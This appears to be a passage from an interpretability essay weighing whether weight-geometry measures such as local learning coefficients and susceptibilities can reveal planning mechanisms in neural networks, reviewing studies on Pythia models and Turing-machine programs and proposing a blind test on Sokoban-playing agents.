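Weight geometry may make it easier to choose inputs for detecting planning. The bracket models responded differently to strings that they all classified correctly, so an input can engage a mechanism without revealing it in the output. A researcher could therefore look for planning on levels that planners and reactive agents both solve, without first finding levels where they behave differently.

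### Many measurements instead of one

Researchers in singular learning theory could fairly reply that they don't have to rely on a single number. A table of refined LLCs or susceptibilities might show where a mechanism is and which inputs engage it, and interventions could then establish what it does.

Gordon and colleagues show that such tables contain a lot of structure. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and measured how each attention head in Pythia-14M responded to them. Without using any labels, an algorithm found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses. Some clusters separated different uses of the same symbol, such as a slash in a division, a date or a web address. Many clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

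About half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler parts, as transcoders do. Anything geometry finds that activation methods miss might be in the other half. But some clusters may lack a match only because the autoencoders were trained on a different model, Pythia-70M. The clusters that Gordon and colleagues describe mostly concern grammar, code and mathematical notation, which are much simpler than plans.

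*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, using programs whose workings are known exactly. Each program is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a few internal states. It should accept strings that contain an A or a 0. The researchers listed 38,019 machines that gave the correct answer on all 28 test strings. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings passed through separate states after the start, while in others they shared states.

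To create a loss landscape, the researchers let each of a machine's 15 adjustable transitions go wrong with some probability, and treated these probabilities as the machine's weights. They then measured the susceptibility of every transition to every string, which gave a table of 420 numbers per machine. They proved that if a machine has separate paths, every row in certain blocks of its table is a mixture of at most two patterns. In the measurements, every machine with separate paths had such blocks, and no other machine did.

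This is clear evidence that geometry can reveal how a program works when its answers do not. The researchers also found groups of machines that became visible at β = 1,000 but not at 1 or 30, which supports the idea that β controls resolution. But these machines were not trained, and the researchers knew which transition each weight belonged to and what property to look for, which they would not know for a trained network.

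Researchers could still follow the same steps to search for planning. They could measure how each group of weights in a Sokoban agent responds to thousands of levels, then look for levels that look quite different but produce similar responses. If those levels all required the agent to go round an obstacle, the most responsive weights would be good candidates for a planning mechanism. The researchers would then patch or ablate the outputs of those weights to test whether the agent uses them to plan.

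### A blind test

In a good test, researchers would identify planners without knowing in advance which agents plan. One group, the trainers, could adapt the bracket experiment to Sokoban. They would train agents on levels in which a coloured tile always marks the best first push, so that an agent could do well either by planning or by following the colour. They would then test the agents on held-out levels with misleading colours to find out which strategy each had learned, and use the blocked-route and waiting tests as further checks. If nearly every agent followed the colour, the trainers could leave the coloured tile out early in training for half the agents, then finish training all of them on the same levels.

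The trainers would then form 40 pairs, each with one planner and one agent that follows the colour. The two agents in a pair would have the same architecture and amount of training, and nearly the same regret and overall weight size. Three teams would receive the weights and the ordinary levels, but not the misleading ones:

- One team would use LLCs and susceptibilities.
- Another would use probes, patching and ablation.
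- The third would use only simple measures, such as the Fisher information and the size of the weights.

Each team would have the same computing budget and a separate set of 20 labelled pairs for choosing its settings. It would then have to identify the agent that plans in each of the 40 pairs. A team that guessed would get 27 or more right about 2% of the time.

The geometry team could score well by identifying only planners that the activation team also finds. The activation team should therefore mark the pairs it cannot decide before anyone reveals the answers. If it marked 20 pairs, the geometry team would need to get at least 15 of them right for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

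Half the pairs should use a memory laid out like the board, as in the known Sokoban planners, and the other half should use a memory with no spatial layout. Probes will probably do well on the first half. The second half is a fairer test of whether geometry can find an unfamiliar form of planning, but its labels would be less certain because the trainers would have to rely mainly on behaviour.

The geometry team might also succeed just by detecting that one agent does more computation than the other. To check for this, the trainers could mix in 20 pairs with no planner, where one agent has learned another demanding task, such as remembering a board that it sees only once. The teams could answer "neither" for any pair. A team that often chose the agent trained on the other task would not be detecting planning specifically.

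Finally, the geometry team would name the weights behind each of its answers, and the trainers would ablate those weights. If the team had found a planning mechanism, the agent should start to fail on levels with misleading colours but still walk and push boxes normally. Ablating other weights of similar importance should not have the same effect.

The LLC of the whole network would probably do little better than guessing, because it varies so much between training runs. Susceptibilities have a better chance, but measuring enough of them to map one checkpoint of Wang and Murfet's small language model took about three times as much computation as training the model. If the geometry team could not identify even the planners with board-like memories, its failure to find planning in some other network would be very weak evidence that the network doesn't plan.
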